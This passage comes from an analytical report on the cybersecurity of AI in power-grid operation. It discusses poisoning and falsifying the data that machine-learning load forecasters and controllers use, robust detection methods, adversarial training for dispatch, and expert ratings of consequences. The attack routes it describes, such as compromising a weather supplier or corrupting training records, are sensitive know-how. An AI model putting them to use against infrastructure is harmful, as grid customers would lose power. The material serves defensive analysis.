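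Shared suppliers could spread one error to many companies. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report, describes how small utilities often buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding AI hardware and software to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, and one possible use is local load forecasting. Those devices may not all run the same model or read the same data. The 13 million figure shows how widely a supplier's mistake could spread, but researchers have not yet measured how widely an attack would.

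Faster action leaves less time for people to notice a problem. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and reviewing each for two minutes would take a person more than nine and a half hours. Stewart and colleagues also warn that several AI controllers might respond to the same event at once and destabilise frequency or voltage, and that staff could lose the skills they need to take over. These concerns are reasonable but supported mostly by argument. Human review didn't reliably improve PJM's forecasts during Winter Storm Elliott, so it is hard to say how much protection an operator loses by reducing human review.

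Stewart and colleagues recommend running a new AI tool alongside human decision-making for several months before it controls anything. For part of that time, an operator could feed falsified data to both the tool and the human decision-makers in a simulator and compare what the attack achieves against each. This would be fairly inexpensive, and published studies lack such a comparison.

### Where AI leaves an attacker less to work with

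Better forecasts should make an attack harder, because ordinary errors use up less of the operator's spare capacity. Suppose an operator can cope with a forecast that is up to 6% too low. If the forecast is 4% too low on a difficult day, an attacker must lower it by more than 2 percentage points to cause a shortage. If a better model's forecast is 2% too low, the attacker must lower it by more than 4 points.

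The benefit lasts only if the operator keeps the spare capacity. Reserve costs money, and a more accurate forecast is a good reason to hold less. If the operator in the example cuts the margin to 4%, the attacker again needs only 2 points. The Swiss load forecasters also showed that accuracy on true data doesn't guarantee robustness.

Evidence for the benefit of AI-run operation is thin. Stewart and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning forecasts combined with live sensor data reduced grid imbalances by up to 30%. That figure is the best case, and it covers normal operation rather than attacks.

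Machine learning can also help find false data. The US Department of Energy has funded work on this, including a 2019 study by Yue, Hong and Wang, *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*, that aimed to keep forecasts accurate when the data are contaminated. An operator could also put such a detector in front of a conventional forecaster, so its benefits don't depend on using AI to make the forecast.

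Some methods discount false records during training instead of trying to remove them first. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, treat each record as the sum of a normal value, an ordinary error and a possible falsification $z$. If $r$ is the gap between the record and the model's current estimate, the method sets

$$z=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |r|\le\sqrt{\delta}\\[2pt] r-\delta/r & \text{if } |r|>\sqrt{\delta}\end{cases}$$

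where $\delta$ controls how suspicious it is. With $\delta=100$ and loads in megawatts, a gap of 5 MW counts as ordinary error. The method attributes 15 MW of a 20 MW gap to falsification, and 99 MW of a 100 MW gap. Exaggerating a false record therefore gains the attacker very little.

Small, consistent changes can still get through. Song and Wang also describe swamping, in which so many records are false that the first estimate is badly wrong and true records look like outliers. They report that their method substantially improved a load forecaster's robustness to attack, but warn that many robust methods tend to fail when an attack corrupts a large share of the data.

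AI-run operation may also speed recovery. According to Stewart and colleagues, Entergy Louisiana's AI system uses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure and to reroute power. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and saved more than 48,000 outage minutes, or about 90 minutes per outage. Those outages would have come from ordinary equipment trouble. In an attack, the recovery tools may depend on the falsified data, which *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* shows can make restoration plans fail.

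### Preparing a dispatch for three failures at once

The most concrete case that AI-run operation narrows what an attack can achieve comes from dispatch. Operators already prepare for single failures, but preparing for three at once is far harder. *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Donti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) studies a realistic grid with 4,622 nodes and 6,133 elements that could fail, such as generators and lines. These elements form more than 38 billion combinations of three, and checking them all at a millisecond each would take over a year.

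Donti and colleagues borrowed the approach of adversarial training and set up a contest between a dispatch $x$ and an attacker who chooses failures $y$:

$$\min_x\ \max_{y}\ C(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le y_j\le 1,\qquad \sum_j y_j\le 3$$

$C$ combines the cost of generation with a penalty for failing to balance the grid. Element $j$ has failed completely when $y_j=1$ and half failed when $y_j=0.5$. Half-failed lines aren't realistic, but they let the software follow gradients towards the worst combination of failures instead of trying every one. The software takes up to ten steps to strengthen the attack, adjusts the dispatch slightly, and repeats. Each step takes about as long for three failures as for one, and the whole calculation took 21 minutes on a laptop.

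The researchers then tested the dispatch on randomly chosen failures. The table shows how many times the grid broke a limit:

| Simultaneous failures | Cases tested | Ordinary optimal power flow | Method for single failures | Donti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6,133 | 59 | 37 | 36 |
| Two | 359,712 | 10,572 | 4,005 | 3,580 |
| Three | 428,730 | 4,086 | 5,391 | 1,122 |

For three failures, the new dispatch cut violations by almost three quarters. The method designed for single failures did worse than ordinary optimal power flow, so preparing for small failures doesn't always help with larger ones. But the ordinary dispatch avoided 191 of the new dispatch's 1,122 violations.

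The method prepares for the worst failures, but the tests used random ones. An attacker who chose which three elements to disable could do more damage than the tests measured. The method also can't prove that a given dispatch is safe, and some combinations of failures cut off part of the grid whatever the dispatch.

The result is also weaker evidence about AI than the paper's title might suggest, because the method solves the grid's physical equations at each step instead of replacing them with a neural network. It takes the demand figures as given, so it offers no direct protection against a false load forecast. It could still help indirectly if an attack on data coincided with equipment failures.

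### How Idaho National Laboratory rates the consequences

Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of attacks on different uses of AI and, separately, the consequences of not using AI. They considered how many customers would lose power and for how long, the risk to life, damage to equipment, cost, and whether staff could still understand the system. The table shows the uses with both ratings:

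| Use of AI | Consequence if an attack succeeds | Consequence of going without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

The researchers rate a successful attack as clearly worse than going without AI only for autonomous control, where an attacker could use false frequency data to make the system split the grid unnecessarily. For finding faults, they consider slower manual work at least as serious as a successful attack, because a fallen line can start a fire before anyone locates it.

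For forecasting, they describe false weather or generation data leading to "reserve shortfalls", and a corrupted model that hides extremes such as cold snaps. They also list a less obvious route through staff corrections that go back into the training data. The model can learn from these and repeat them later, even when they are wrong.

These ratings are expert judgements about what could happen if an attack worked. They aren't based on simulations and don't estimate how likely an attack is to work. Stewart and colleagues warn that the same use could rank differently at another utility. The Department of Energy commissioned the report, but the report's disclaimer separates the researchers' opinions from the government's. The researchers cite a 2023 Department of Homeland Security assessment as a source for the risk that altered sensor data will cause AI to make wrong decisions.

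Operators can now rate their own planned uses of AI with Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*. It gives each use a risk score from 1 to 45, based on nine kinds of consequence, and identifies relevant threats such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A score based on the operator's circumstances is probably more useful than a national ranking, because the harm from a false forecast depends heavily on spare capacity.

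### Would an attacker choose something simpler?

An intruder who can alter an operator's live data may have easier ways to cause a power cut. In December 2015, intruders who had broken into three Ukrainian distribution companies opened circuit breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They did not need to mislead a forecast. Luo and colleagues mention this attack to show why power companies need better cybersecurity. Chen and colleagues likewise cite a demonstration by Idaho National Laboratory in which manipulated protective relays made a generator fall out of step with the grid.

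How strong this objection is depends on what the attacker can reach:

| Data the attacker alters | Access needed | Simpler use of the same access |
|---|---|---|
| Live readings used by a controller | The control network | Switching equipment directly, if the access includes commands |
| Training records | The utility's archive, or an insider | Deleting or locking the records |
| A supplier's weather forecast | The supplier, or its connection to the operator | Cutting off the data |
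| The attacker's own consumption | Ordinary control of the attacker's equipment | Exploiting a payment rule, as the New England mills did |

The objection is strongest for learned controllers, where the direct comparison also shows the largest effect, so it weakens the argument that AI-run operation widens what an attack can achieve. It isn't decisive even there, because an attacker might be able to change a sensor's readings without being able to send commands. An attack using false readings could also go unnoticed for longer than one that opens breakers, which would be discovered at once.

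The argument that an attacker could simply open breakers instead of manipulating forecasts is much weaker for weather data, because an attacker who compromises a supplier never enters the operator's network. Cutting off the data would be simpler than falsifying it, but the operator would notice and could use another source. A plausible false forecast might go unnoticed until demand rose the next day. The attacker would still have to overcome averaging across suppliers, later forecasts and spare capacity, so causing a blackout could still be hard even if the data is easy to access.

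The skill needed to mount an attack is also falling. Chen and colleagues published the code for their load-forecasting attacks so that others could test their own models. Releasing the code helps defenders more than attackers as long as utilities run the tests.

### Has it happened?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone disrupting a power grid by falsifying the inputs or training data of a machine-learning forecaster, solver or controller. The attacks in published research are simulations or tests on recorded data.

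None of the closest real cases is a confirmed attack on a grid that fed false data to a machine-learning model. The New England paper mills corrupted a baseline to collect payments, but the baseline was a simple calculation and the grid wasn't their target. ERCOT traced abnormal prices to false inputs but did not attribute those inputs to an attacker. Stewart and colleagues cite a cyberattack that disrupted a Canadian utility's power meters, which load forecasters can learn from, but disrupting meters is different from feeding a model believable false readings.

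No such attack has been confirmed, which is some evidence that these attacks are rare or unattractive. That evidence would be stronger if utilities could reliably recognise an attack, but many may lack the records to tell one from an ordinary bad forecast.
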